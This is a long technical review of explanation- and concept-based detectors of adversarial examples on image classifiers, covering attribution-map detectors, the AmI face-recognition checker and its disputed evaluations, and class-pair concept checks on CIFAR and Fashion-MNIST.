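| Ko and Lim | gradient map | MNIST | AUROC 0.93–0.996 | AUROC only |
| Vardhan and colleagues | five kinds of map | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 98–100% | 0.6–1.1% |

These scores measure how well the detectors catch attacks, which is weak evidence of how well they would catch ordinary mistakes. Vardhan and colleagues counted false alarms only among images that the network had labelled correctly, and did not report how often the detectors flagged the 15% of CIFAR-10 images that it got wrong without an attack. The CIFAR-10 test in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* included 9,339 clean images, exactly the number out of 10,000 that its network labels correctly, so it apparently left out the network's ordinary mistakes too. Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of attacks, but it means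 that a 99% detection rate in this literature is no evidence that a checker would catch an ordinary mistake, such as a blurred heron labelled as a stork.

### Where does the explanation go when the label flips?

For the mask design, Nguyen and colleagues assume that the explanation stays with the true class when the network's label changes. The later designs, which judge whether an explanation looks normal for the network's label, allow it to follow a false label but assume that it will look odd for that label. These assumptions place different demands on faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the network's output depends on.

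If an attack changes the network's prediction but not the mask, the mask cannot be a faithful explanation of the new prediction. When tiny changes across the image turn "peacock" into "owl", the output depends on those changes, so a faithful explanation would have to include them. The mask instead shows what usually matters to the network in images of this kind. In effect, the checker is the second step of another image classifier, which first reduces the image to a mask and then classifies the mask. This weakens the claim that the checker tests the network's reasons. The checker also can't use any information that the mask leaves out.

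Judging whether a map is normal for the predicted label requires the explanation to respond to the network. If the attack left the map unchanged, the detector could still catch a peacock labelled "owl", because a peacock's map would be abnormal for an owl. But the detectors in this group compute their maps from the attacked network, and the maps do change. Clean images of a class must then also have similar maps, or the detector will raise many false alarms. The attack must also make the network produce the false label in an unusual way. If the network responded exactly as it does to a real owl, even a perfectly faithful map would look like an owl's, and the image would pass.

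The evidence suggests that explanations of attacked images often fall between the true class and the false one. *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* examines an image of a car that an attack caused the network to classify as a cat. The SHAP values of clean cars form five distinctive rows. After the attack, two of these rows remained, and part of a pattern typical of cats had appeared. When the researchers plotted the explanations of many images in two dimensions, the clean ones formed ten clusters, one per class, and most of the attacked ones formed a separate cluster. Such explanations are abnormal for the false label, but a checker has no clear way to recover the true label from them.

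In *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) found some evidence that maps follow the attack. When they blacked out the 5% of pixels with the largest gradients for the false label, the share of adversarial examples that fooled the network fell from 100% to about 65%. The attack therefore seems to rely on pixels that the map marks as important. However, the comparison lacks a control with randomly chosen pixels, and attacks that only just cross a class boundary may fail after almost any disturbance.

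Under either assumption, the system misses an attack that makes the explanation resemble one for the false class. An attack designed to fool only the network is not optimized to do this, so the results depend heavily on what the attacker knows.

### How much does the explanation contribute?

A detector that receives maps may do well because attacks leave marks almost everywhere, including in the image. X-Ensemble, a system by Wang and colleagues, allows a rare comparison because four of its detectors each receive one kind of attribution map and a fifth receives only the image. A random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, combines the five outputs. The table gives AUROC on CIFAR-10 for four of the attacks. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient map that discards negative signals during the backward pass through the network.

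| Attack | Image only | Plain gradient map | Guided backpropagation map | All five combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PGD, untargeted | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| DeepFool | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| C&W, untargeted | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The image alone was enough to detect FGSM and PGD, which change many pixels by similar amounts and leave a texture that a neural network can learn to recognise. Explanation maps were clearly better than the image alone for detecting DeepFool and C&W, which search for the smallest change that fools the network. So a high score against FGSM, PGD or BIM, such as Saito and Wang's, is weak evidence that the detector needed the explanation, while a high score against C&W is better evidence.

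The advantage shrank when the attacker had no access to the network. Wang and colleagues also generated adversarial examples on a substitute network and kept those that fooled the real one. The AUROC of the combined detector fell to 0.79 for DeepFool and 0.82 for untargeted C&W. Such attacks succeed less often, but these results count against Amosy's argument that an attack with full access to the network is the harder test for a detector. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch, because they trained their detectors on attacks made for the protected network.

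Some detectors use the map in a way that has little to do with recognisable reasons. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, set each pixel to zero in turn and record how much the probability of the predicted class falls:

φᵢ(x) = f(x)_c − f(x without pixel i)_c

Yang and colleagues then ignore where the important pixels are and keep only the spread of the importance scores, measured as the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Attacked images tend to have a larger spread. Yang and colleagues suspect that attacks move an image into a region where the network's output is unstable, which would explain the larger spread without reference to recognizable features such as tail feathers or round faces.

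Measuring the spread worked for attacks that only just changed the label but failed when the attacker aimed for a confident wrong prediction. The full method therefore also measures the spread for neurons in the middle layers, where traces of uncertainty remain, and uses a classifier trained on attacked images to combine the measurements.

The detector in *PASA* adds random noise to the image and measures how much the network's output and the attribution map change. The map comes from integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient over a series of images running from a blank one, u, to the actual one, x. For a network with a single layer and weights w, the score of pixel i has a simple form:

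IGᵢ = [F(x) − F(u)] · wᵢ(xᵢ − uᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ(xⱼ − uⱼ)

The map gives each pixel a share of the total change in the output F, so noise that changes the output more also changes the map more, roughly in proportion. In this simple case, the map's sensitivity mostly repeats information already in the output. Deep networks need not follow the formula closely, so their maps may add more information.

The direction of the effect also varies. On MNIST, noise changed attacked images more than clean ones, but on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet it changed them less. *PASA* attributes the second result to clean colour photographs lying close to class boundaries and attacked ones lying far from the training data, where a little noise makes no difference. This is nearly the reverse of what Yang and colleagues suspect. *PASA* may be right about strong attacks and Yang and colleagues about weak ones, but neither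 account would let a designer predict the direction for a new set of images.

Detection was correspondingly uneven. With thresholds set for a 1% false-alarm rate on ImageNet, the method caught 99% of weak PGD attacks on one network and only 4% of FGSM attacks of the same size. On CIFAR-10, it caught 82% of C&W attacks on one network and 7% on another. The thresholds come from clean images alone, but the experimenters chose the amount of noise by testing on adversarial examples, so the method depends partly on known attacks.

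### Later tests and informed attackers

All these scores date from 2017 to 2024 and apply to the networks and attacks of their time, and other researchers got worse results when they repeated some of the work. *PASA* reports tests of a simplified version of Yang and colleagues' method, using integrated gradients and only the final layer. It reached an average AUROC of 0.90 on MNIST but only 0.51 and 0.61 on two CIFAR-10 networks, where 0.50 is chance. A good result on MNIST can therefore be a poor guide to performance on photographs. These results do not refute the full method, because Yang and colleagues had already found that the final layer is not enough for confident attacks and that integrated gradients work less well than removing pixels.

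Most of the headline scores come from oblivious attacks, in which the attacker ignores the checker. Nguyen and colleagues, Amosy, Saito and Wang, and Ko and Lim tested only these. *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* leaves attackers who know about the checker to future work, and notes that its SHAP values are hard to attack with gradients.

Detection scores were lower in the few tests with informed attackers. When the attacker also manipulated one of the five maps used by Vardhan and colleagues, the worst average detection rate was 89%, though the researchers could not manipulate all five at once. Bhusal, Alam and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of explanation methods in security applications* that an attack on the map reduced the noise-based detector's AUROC by 25% to 30%. They add that the detector is also weaker against attacks measured by L1 (the sum of all pixel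 changes) or L2, even when those attacks don't target the map.

Wang and colleagues tested examples optimised against one of their detectors. Between 26% and 45% of these escaped the combined system, but only about a tenth of those that escaped also fooled the network. This was not a full test of an adaptive attack, because the examples were not optimised against both models.

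## Can a network rebuilt around recognisable facial features check the original?

An attribution map explains one prediction, so a checker that uses these maps needs a new map for every image. AmI ("Attacks meet Interpretability"), the face-recognition system by Tao and colleagues, avoids this by building the explanation into the checker. Its checker is a copy of the network in which the neurons for eyes, nose and mouth have more influence.

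### Finding the neurons for a nose

AmI was built for VGG-Face, a widely used face-recognition network. Software outlines the parts of a face, and people label the outlines as left eye, right eye, nose or mouth. To find the neurons for the nose, Tao and colleagues follow three steps:

1. Substitute the nose. They paste other people's noses into a photograph and run each version through the network. In every layer, they keep the neurons whose activation (output value) changes by more than the median for that layer.
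2. Preserve the nose. They paste the original nose into photographs of other people, and keep the neurons whose activation changes by no more than the median.
3. Intersect the two sets. The neurons that pass both tests are the "witnesses" for the nose.

The first step finds neurons that change when the nose changes, but some of these react to almost any change in the picture. Ideally, a witness would change only when the nose does, which is hard to test directly. The second step tests the logically equivalent condition that the neuron stays the same when the nose stays the same, so it rules out neurons that passed the first step because they react to everything.

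Tao and colleagues used ten photographs and a majority vote to select the witness neurons. No layer had more than 19 witnesses for any one feature, although the layers contain between 64 and 4,096 neurons.

They swapped noses instead of covering them with a black rectangle because people all have noses and differ only in their shape. But they tested the witnesses only on whether a feature was present. A small classifier given the witness activations was correct on 93.5% to 99% of test images from the VGG Face collection, depending on the feature. The same classifier was correct on 83% to 95.5% when given the activations of a late layer that other researchers regard as a summary of the face. These results show that the witnesses respond to noses, but they are weaker evidence that the witnesses respond to differences between people's noses.

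### Strengthening and weakening

The copy needs no further training. As a photograph passes through it, AmI rescales the activations in each layer. A neuron that is not a witness is weakened if its activation v is above μ, the average activation of the witnesses in that layer:

v′ = v · exp(−(v − μ) / (ασ))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the witness activations, and α is 100. An activation one standard deviation above the average therefore shrinks by 1%, and one ten standard deviations above shrinks by about 10%.

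Witnesses grow according to a second formula:

v′ = εv + [1 − exp(−(v − min) / (βσ))] · v

With ε = 1.15, every witness grows by at least 15%. The term in square brackets can add as much as another 100%, with larger increases for witnesses further above the minimum activation, min. A smaller β makes this term rise faster. A witness three standard deviations above the minimum is multiplied by 1.20 if β is 60, the published setting, and by 1.60 if β is 5. Tao and colleagues chose ε and β using 100 unaltered photographs.

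AmI also trims the edges of some internal activation grids and stretches the remainder back to full size. In one layer, for instance, it cuts a 28-by-28 grid to 24 by 24 and enlarges it again. It does this only to neurons that are not witnesses, and Tao and colleagues count it as part of the weakening. They do not report results for the weakening formula without the trimming. Because the formula barely changes activations near the average, much of the weakening's effect may come from the trimming, which has little to do with facial features such as noses or eyes.

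### The original results

Tao and colleagues tested AmI on seven attacks, with 100 adversarial images for each. Five were FGSM, BIM and three versions of C&W. The other two repaint part of the picture, one with a patch and one with a pair of glasses.

AmI detected 94% of the attacks on average and flagged 9.91% of unaltered photographs. Its false-alarm rate was 9.0% on 1,000 photographs from another collection, CelebA. Feature squeezing, which reduces colour depth and smooths the image, detected 55% of the attacks with a false-alarm rate of 23.3%.

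Each test used 100 images, so each detection rate is approximate. The 85% for the glasses attack is compatible with a true rate from about 77% to 91%.

Tao and colleagues also tested partial versions of AmI. They ran each targeted attack with two choices of target, so the averages below cover twelve tests.

| Version | Average detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full AmI | 94% | 9.9% |
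| Witnesses from substitution only | 95% | 20.4% |
| Witnesses from preservation only | 90% | 30.6% |
| Weakening only | 89% | 7.9% |
| Strengthening only | 58% | 2.3% |
| Without the nose witnesses | 93% | 27.4% |

Using the substitution step without the preservation step detects slightly more attacks but doubles the false alarms. Tao and colleagues explain that either step alone selects too many neurons, and that strengthening them all makes the copy misidentify ordinary faces.

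Removing the witnesses for the nose lowers detection by one percentage point and nearly triples the false alarms. Removing those for an eye or the mouth roughly doubles the false alarms. Tao and colleagues concluded from the small losses in detection that AmI is robust to the choice of witnesses, but the increase in false alarms is inconsistent with this.

With strengthening alone, AmI detected 76% to 100% of the C&W examples but only 8% to 19% of the patches and glasses. A conference reviewer of the paper by Tao and colleagues asked why. A possible reason is that C&W searches for the smallest change that fools the network, so its examples may lie close to a boundary between two identities, where a slight disturbance can change the name. A patch alters its pixels heavily and can push the image well past the boundary. If this is right, AmI detected some of the C&W examples because they were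 fragile, and detecting them would not show that the network had ignored the eyes, nose and mouth.

### Attacks that ignored the checker

The NeurIPS conference selected the paper as a spotlight, a distinction given to the top 3% of submissions. None of the three reviewers asked about an attacker who knew of the checker, and one said they were not an expert on adversarial methods.

Within months, Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, reported that AmI was "completely ineffective" against untargeted attacks. He picked a wrong identity at random and altered a photograph until the original network gave that identity with high confidence. He made the image without using the checker, then tested whether the checker gave the same wrong identity. If it did not, he tried again. He eventually succeeded with every photograph, without changing any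 pixel value by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the detection rate was 0%, lower than the false-alarm rate.

The median number of attempts was 25, so if every attempt had the same chance, about 3% of them succeeded. Carlini treats the others as images that AmI would have rejected, which would mean that AmI stopped about 97% of single attempts. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, since Tao and colleagues counted single images, whereas Carlini counted photographs for which some attack eventually worked.

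Carlini's count is the relevant one if the attacker can retry in private, as anyone with a copy of VGG-Face and the published AmI code can. An attacker who had to submit each attempt to a live system would typically be flagged many times before succeeding. The attacker in this test also accepted any wrong identity. Unlocking a particular person's account requires being identified as that person, which Carlini did not test.

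Carlini also complained that the paper contained no threat model and no specific claim about robustness. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) define a threat model as a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, a claim of security is either untestable or trivially false, since an unrestricted attacker could replace the whole picture.

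Tao and colleagues told Carlini privately that they had meant attackers to change each pixel value by at most 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255. That limit cannot apply to the patch and glasses attacks, which repaint part of the face. The 94% is therefore an average over attackers with quite different powers, and a critic could not have known from the paper which of them AmI was supposed to stop.

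Carlini and colleagues consider resistance to an oblivious attack the bare minimum for a defence, so failing such a test is strong evidence that the defence is insecure, and passing it is only weak evidence of security. Carlini expected an attack aimed at AmI itself to need far fewer attempts.

### One parameter, retuned for each attack

In reply, Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) reran both studies. Their paper, *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, reported that AmI depends heavily on its parameters and can detect Carlini's attack when those are set differently. Ma withdrew the paper nine days after posting it. Ma and Ye reported detailed results on the subject in 2025.

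They used the original code and data in Caffe, the software framework Tao and colleagues had used for AmI. With β at its published value of 60, they could not reproduce the published detection rates. They then varied β until the rates matched.

| Attack | Published detection rate | Ma and Ye, β = 60 | β that matches the published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first target | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, second target | 98% | 40% | 8 |
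| Glasses, first target | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, second target | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| BIM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

Matching six results took five different values of β. An operator has to choose one value before knowing which attack will come, so no operator could achieve all of these rates at once.

Ma and Ye infer that the published scores came from tuning β, but their evidence supports this only weakly. If detection rises smoothly as β falls, some value will match almost any score, whatever produced the original. The failure at β = 60 is more informative, because Tao and colleagues said they had used that setting. Ma and Ye also don't report false-alarm rates for the matching values, so the published rate of 9.91% may not apply to them.

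Ma and Ye next used Carlini's code to generate 6,705 images. Three of these fooled the network and escaped AmI with β at 60, but AmI flagged all three with β at 5. Ma and Ye describe this as a 100% detection rate under Carlini's conditions and suggest that he tested AmI with an unsuitable setting.

They also object that Carlini evaluated AmI only on examples that had escaped it, which makes a detection rate of 0% inevitable for that set. This is a fair reason not to read the 0% as the share of all attempts that AmI would catch, but it doesn't refute Carlini's finding that every photograph had some altered version that escaped. Retesting three old examples also doesn't show that a new search would fail, because those examples had been selected for escaping the checker at β = 60.

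### Why did β = 5 catch everything?

Ma and Ye's counts suggest a less flattering explanation for the perfect score. Ma and Ye sorted the images into the five possible outcomes, based on whether the network and the checker named the right person.

| Outcome | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 4,241 | 437 |
| Only the checker wrong (false alarm) | 10 | 4,948 |
| Only the network wrong (true alarm) | 4 | 0 |
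| Both wrong, same name (shared error) | 3 | 0 |
| Both wrong, different names (true alarm) | 6 | 1,320 |
| Total | 4,264 | 6,705 |

With β at 5, the network named the right person in 5,385 images, but the checker disagreed on 4,948 of them, a false-alarm rate of 92%. AmI flagged 6,268 images in all, and the network was wrong on only 1,320 (21%) of those. Since the network was wrong on 19.7% of all the images, a flagged image was barely more likely to be an error than an average one. The AUROC was 54%, close to chance.

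The checker named the right person in only 437 of the 6,705 images. For each of the network's 1,320 errors, including the three that had previously escaped detection, it gave a different wrong name. So much strengthening appears to have left the checker largely unable to recognise faces, so it detects errors as a random guesser would, by rarely agreeing with the network.

The rebuilt network's agreement with the original was still informative. None of the 437 unflagged predictions was wrong, whereas about 86 would have been if AmI had flagged images at random. But an operator who accepted only those predictions would have to review more than nine images in ten.

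All the images behind the 92% came from an attack program, so the correctly classified ones are failed attacks rather than ordinary photographs. Someone who wanted to detect tampering might welcome a flag on a failed attack, but Ma and Ye count it as a false alarm because the network's answer was right. Their definition is appropriate for detecting errors. They do not report how many untouched photographs AmI flags at β = 5, and that rate could be lower.

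The two columns also cannot be compared directly, because they cover different numbers of images. Ma and Ye explain the smaller total by saying 4,264 of the 6,705 attacks were successful at β = 60. Yet the network named the right person in 4,251 of those images, so it made 13 errors in the first column, compared with 1,320 in the second. Changing β alters only the copy, so it should not change the network's errors on the same images. If the smaller set is part of the larger one, the 2,441 missing images contain the other 1,307 errors, and the first column gives little evidence of how AmI handles successful attacks at β = 60.

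The high share of failed attacks also casts some doubt on the estimate that AmI stopped 97% of Carlini's single attempts. Some of the attempts he discarded may have failed because they did not fool the network in Caffe, in which case AmI had nothing to detect.

### The same check on different computers

AmI's results also depended on the computer that ran it. Tao and colleagues released their code for the Caffe framework and later added a PyTorch version. Ma and Ye tested AmI on adversarial photographs, using Caffe on Linux and PyTorch on Windows and on a Mac.

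The original network classified an attacked photograph of person 1997 in the VGG-Face list as "32" in all three set-ups. The checker also gave the label "32" on Linux, so AmI missed the attack. It gave "845" on Windows and "722" on the Mac, so AmI flagged the image in both cases. AmI missed all four of the successful attacks listed in the Linux test and detected two of four on the Mac.

These numbers are very small, and Ma and Ye ran Caffe on only one operating system, so they cannot fully separate the effect of the framework from that of the operating system. They suggest that the Caffe and PyTorch versions of VGG-Face differ in accuracy, which could explain some of the differences between frameworks, but not those between Windows and the Mac, where both tests used PyTorch.

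The network's predictions also varied between machines. For person 441, the attack made the network predict the wrong name on Linux and the Mac, and the checker predicted the same wrong name, so the attack was missed. On Windows, the network predicted the right name but the checker predicted a wrong one, which caused a false alarm. An operator would therefore have to measure the rates of missed attacks and false alarms again on the machine that will run the check.

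### Scoring detection and false alarms together

Ranking detectors only by the attacks they catch would put AmI without the preservation step above the full system, and β = 5 above β = 60.

A recent contest on face images scored both missed attacks and false alarms on clean images. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes five entries, none of them built on explanations. One flagged no clean images but missed every attack. The entry that missed the fewest attacks, 0.16%, flagged 17% of clean images. The winner missed slightly more attacks, 0.19%, but flagged only 3.5% of clean images. These last two entries came from the same team and used the same type of network with different training lengths and thresholds. Their AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.9992 and 0.9995, so that measure would not have shown the fivefold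 difference in false alarms.

Detection rates also depend on which images count as attacks. Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, count an attack only if the network was right before the alteration and wrong afterwards, which excludes failed attacks from the detection rate. In their stated threat model, the attacker has full access to the network and can change any pixel value by at most 3/255. Their detector uses the internal features of CLIP, a network that matches images with text. In their main test, it caught 99.97% of the successful attacks and flagged 27 of 100,000 normal images.

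If one image in 1,000 were a successful attack, about 79% of the images flagged at those rates would be attacks. At AmI's published rates, fewer than 1% would be, although its 94% detection rate looks close to the newer detector's. The attacks in Wan and Yang's test were designed to fool only the network, so the 79% applies to an attacker who ignores the detector.

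## Do detected concepts that contradict the predicted class reveal an attack or an error?

AmI works only for faces, but concepts could extend the idea to other kinds of images. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) suggested recording how strongly a network usually responds to concepts such as "striped" for each class, and raising an alert when suspicious images have unusual scores for their predicted class. In a small test with FGSM attacks, images wrongly classified as "zebra" scored differently for "striped" than real zebras did.

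Someone still has to choose the concepts and collect examples of each. Nanda and colleagues avoid this work by deriving the concepts from the class labels.

### A concept for every pair of classes

In principle, every group of classes could have a concept for what sets it apart. Three classes would give seven concepts, and 100 classes about 10³⁰. Nanda and colleagues therefore kept only the concepts shared by exactly two classes. With cats, dogs and zebras there are three, and each class has its own profile:

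| Concept | Cat | Dog | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by cats and dogs | yes | yes | no |
| Shared by cats and zebras | yes | no | yes |
| Shared by dogs and zebras | no | yes | yes |

A second output layer detects the concepts. It is added to a trained network, next to the layer that predicts the class, and the network's original layers are frozen. It gives each concept a number between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as a detection. Training it needs no extra labelling, because every photograph of a dog is a positive example for every pair that includes dogs.

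A prediction passes the check if

(1/M) Σᵢ 1[ĉᵢ = cᵢ(ŷ)] ≥ t.

Here M is the number of concepts, ĉᵢ is 1 if the new layer detects concept i and 0 if not, and cᵢ(ŷ) is concept i's value in the profile of the predicted class ŷ. The bracket is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, so the left side is the share of concepts that match.

Suppose an attack makes the network label a cat "zebra", but the concept layer still detects the cat's profile (yes, yes, no). The zebra's profile is (no, yes, yes), so only the second of the three concepts matches, and the system flags the image.

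With ten classes there are 45 concepts. Each class has nine of them, and the profiles of any two classes differ on 16 concepts. Nanda and colleagues set the threshold t to 1 for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, so one wrong concept prediction among the 45 is enough to flag an input.

For CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 classes, they set t to 0.98. This is less strict than it looks. There are 4,950 pairs, and each class belongs to only 99 of them, so a layer that detected nothing at all would match exactly 98% of every profile and pass every prediction. (The paper gives the total as 4,095, apparently a slip. With that total, an empty answer would match 97.6% and just fail.)

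### How many ordinary errors does it catch?

The first three columns of figures below come from the paper. The others are calculated from these, and rounding could shift them by a few points.

| Images | Network's error rate | Predictions flagged | Flagged but correct | Precision | Errors caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11% | 9% | 48% | 52% | about 43% | 5% |
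| Fashion-MNIST | 8% | 30% | 77% | 23% | about 91% | 25% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41% | 16% | 30% | 70% | about 28% | 8% |

The check is informative on all three datasets, since flagged predictions are wrong more often than average. Precision is highest on CIFAR-100, where 70% of flagged predictions are wrong, but flagging images at random would give 41%. The improvement over random flagging is largest on CIFAR-10, where a flagged prediction is nearly five times as likely to be wrong as an average one.

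On Fashion-MNIST, the check catches nine in ten errors but flags almost a third of all predictions. The error rate falls from 8% across all predictions to 1% among those not flagged. On CIFAR-100, the error rate falls only from 41% to 35%.

The choice of concepts also affects the trade-off. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the 45 pairs of classes on CIFAR-10 with the 120 groups of three, the share of flagged predictions rose from 9% to 11%. The check then caught about half of the errors, and 49% of the flagged predictions were errors.

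They also asked whether flagged images are hard for people to classify. Online workers saw 344 CIFAR-10 images for one second each and chose one of the ten classes. With the results weighted to represent the whole test set, workers were right on 91% of the images that passed the check and 83% of those it flagged. Workers also disagreed more about the flagged images.

This supports the idea that many flagged images are unclear, but the check also failed to flag some unclear images. On the network's unflagged errors, people were right 84% of the time and disagreed with each other about as much as on the flagged images.

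People classified the flagged images much more accurately than the network, which was right on 42% of them in this part of the study. Sending these images to a person, even one who looks for only a second, would raise overall accuracy from about 88% to 92%.

The number of detected concepts is a further hint. A clear CIFAR-10 image should produce nine. The network was wrong most often on flagged images with fewer than six. These images were also over-represented among those that people could not agree on, but they make up only 0.7% of the test set.

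### Attacks on the label alone

For the attack tests, Nanda and colleagues took images that the network had labelled correctly and altered them until the label was wrong, without regard to the concept layer. The check flagged these shares:

| Images | FGSM | DeepFool | C&W | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 41% | 100% | 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 45% | 49% | 50% |

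The false-alarm rate on Fashion-MNIST is 25%, so if one input in 1,000 were an attack, only about 0.3% of flagged inputs would be attacks. On CIFAR-10, about 1% would be.

The lenient threshold may explain part of the poor result on CIFAR-100. An attack that leaves the concept layer detecting almost no concepts could go unnoticed on that dataset but would be caught on the other two.

The DeepFool result on CIFAR-10 is harder to explain. Because t is 1, the 59% of examples that passed the check must have matched the wrong class's profile on all 45 answers. A very small alteration, aimed only at the label, also changed 16 concept detections. Yet C&W also searches for small alterations, and the check caught all of its examples.

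### An attack on the label and the concepts together

Nanda and colleagues then attacked their own check. They modified PGD so that each step pushed the image away from its correct label and towards concept detections that fit the new label. The attack stopped once the label was wrong and the prediction passed the check.

The attack succeeded, but it needed much larger changes to the image than an attack on the label alone. The average L2 distance from the original image was 5.31 compared with 0.31 on CIFAR-10, and 3.16 compared with 0.26 on Fashion-MNIST. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 5.31 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about 0.10, while 0.31 changes each by about 0.006.

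When people were shown a mixture of original and altered images, they correctly judged whether an image had been altered 85% of the time for the attack on both layers, but only 50% of the time, no better than guessing, for the attack on the label alone. When they saw the original and altered images side by side, their accuracy rose to 96% and 59%, respectively.

These results are better evidence of security than most checkers have, because the attacker knew about the check. But they come from one search method, and a better one might find smaller changes. The distances on CIFAR-10 also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 5.62, so a few very large changes probably raise the average and many images may need much smaller ones. Visible changes deter an attacker only if someone looks at the images, and nobody does in a system that automatically accepts predictions that pass the check.

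### Compared with a confidence score

A confidence score needs no concept layer, so Nanda and colleagues tested whether it would work as well as the concept-based method. They used temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before the softmax so that the probabilities better match the observed accuracy. They then accepted the most confident predictions, with the cut-off set so that both methods accepted the same share.

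The two methods performed almost identically on ordinary errors in all three collections. The concept layer therefore adds little beyond the network's own confidence for detecting these errors.

The confidence check and the concept check differed greatly under attack. On CIFAR-10, an attacker needed an average distance of 0.35 to produce a wrong label with enough confidence to pass, compared with 0.31 to change the label at all and 5.31 to pass the concept check. On Fashion-MNIST, the average distance for passing the confidence check was 0.49.

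A different kind of check shows the same pattern. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) applied six mild changes to each image, such as a slight rotation or blur, and measured how stable the prediction was. On unaltered images, stability detected errors less well than the highest softmax probability did in every family of models. For one group of networks, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it required 8 to 15 times as much computation. But stability was better at detecting weak PGD attacks, with an AUROC of 0.83 compared with 0.37 for the softmax probability. A score below 0.5 means the network tended to be more confident about attacked images than clean ones.

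On ordinary images, low confidence and failed checks probably tend to have the same cause, an unclear picture. An attack can directly raise the classifier's confidence in a wrong label, so a check that doesn't depend on confidence is probably more useful there. Kalita and Singh found that an attacker who also made the wrong label stable could evade their detector, though far fewer attacks then succeeded.

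### Must people be able to name the concepts?

It is doubtful whether the pair concepts describe what a prediction rests on.

CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes, so 24 of the 45 pairs of classes combine an animal with a vehicle. Dogs and airplanes, for example, share no obvious property that every other class lacks. Nanda and colleagues expected the detectors for such pairs to be inaccurate and suggested dropping them. Yet 91% of predictions passed a test that required all 45 detectors to agree with the label, including the one for dogs and airplanes. That detector must have learned to detect whether an image shows either a dog or an airplane, which requires recognising the two classes but no shared property.

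The concept layer is therefore close to a second classifier that uses error-correcting output codes. In this technique, each class has a string of yes-or-no answers, a small classifier predicts each answer, and the nearest string determines the class. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge the similarity and point out that their method can also reject a prediction. The redundancy could explain much of the resistance to attack, since an attacker has to change many answers at once, whether or not the answers mean anything. A test with randomly chosen groups of classes would help show whether it does.

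Naming the concepts would not solve the problem by itself. An earlier version of the method, from Nanda, Ali and colleagues' *Unifying model explainability and robustness via reasoning labels*, took its concepts from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge. It linked "panda" to "animal", "paws" and "spots", and "bus" to "tires", "seats" and "engine". If the network predicted "panda" but the detectors found seats and an engine, the system rejected the prediction. On CIFAR-10, this version caught more than 95% of FGSM examples, similar to the 98% caught with unnamed concepts.

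But these labels also apply to whole classes. "Eggs" is one of the labels for birds, so every photograph of a bird counts as an example of eggs in training, even if it shows none. The detector can therefore match its training labels by recognising birds, without learning to recognise eggs.

Named concepts help the person who receives the flag. "Panda, but with seats and an engine" is a reason to look at the picture again, while "dog, but without the property shared by dogs and airplanes" is no help. The names are useful only if the concept detectors are reliable. *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning* (Peng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that change the detected concepts without changing the predicted class. In a checker, such attacks would cause a false alarm.

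### Two outputs from the same features

In Nanda and colleagues' design, the class layer and the concept layer both receive the output of the network's last hidden layer, so anything that misleads the earlier layers misleads both.

On CIFAR-10, the check misses 57% of ordinary errors, and in each of these cases the concept layer produced the full concept profile of the wrong class. A separate model would make some of the same mistakes, but it would not reuse the features that caused the classifier's errors.

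An attack that targets only the label also has to change these shared features. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019) found that such attacks made detectors for objects related to the false label more active in a network's deeper layers. When an attack changed the predicted label from "table lamp" to "studio couch", the signal for "sofa" grew stronger. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that attacks change the importance and ranking of the concepts in a layer, and that strong attacks can replace some of them.

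A model's concept and class predictions can still disagree, because the layers that produce them weight the shared features differently. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) presents an attack designed to change a model's predicted class while keeping its concept predictions the same. A concept check would easily detect this attack, since the old concepts would contradict the new class.

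The design allows the concept layer to be attached closer to the input, which might make it harder for an attack on the label to change the concepts to match. Nanda and colleagues leave comparing such arrangements to future work.

### Attributes that follow the false label

In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples with Attributes*, Gulshad, Metzen and colleagues (2019) measured how far concepts move when an attacker targets only the label. They used attributes that people had assigned to each class by hand, such as "blue head" or "has claws". Their three datasets covered 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes, 230 mixed classes with 359, and 200 bird species with 312.

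One model predicts a list of attribute values from a network's features and assigns the input to the class whose list is closest to the predicted one. The researchers attacked the ordinary classifier built on the same features, then examined the predicted attributes.

For most attacked images, the predicted attributes were closer to those of the false class than the true class. In one example, the model correctly predicted a red belly and a blue head for a painted bunting. After the attack, it predicted a white belly and a white head, and the label became "herring gull".

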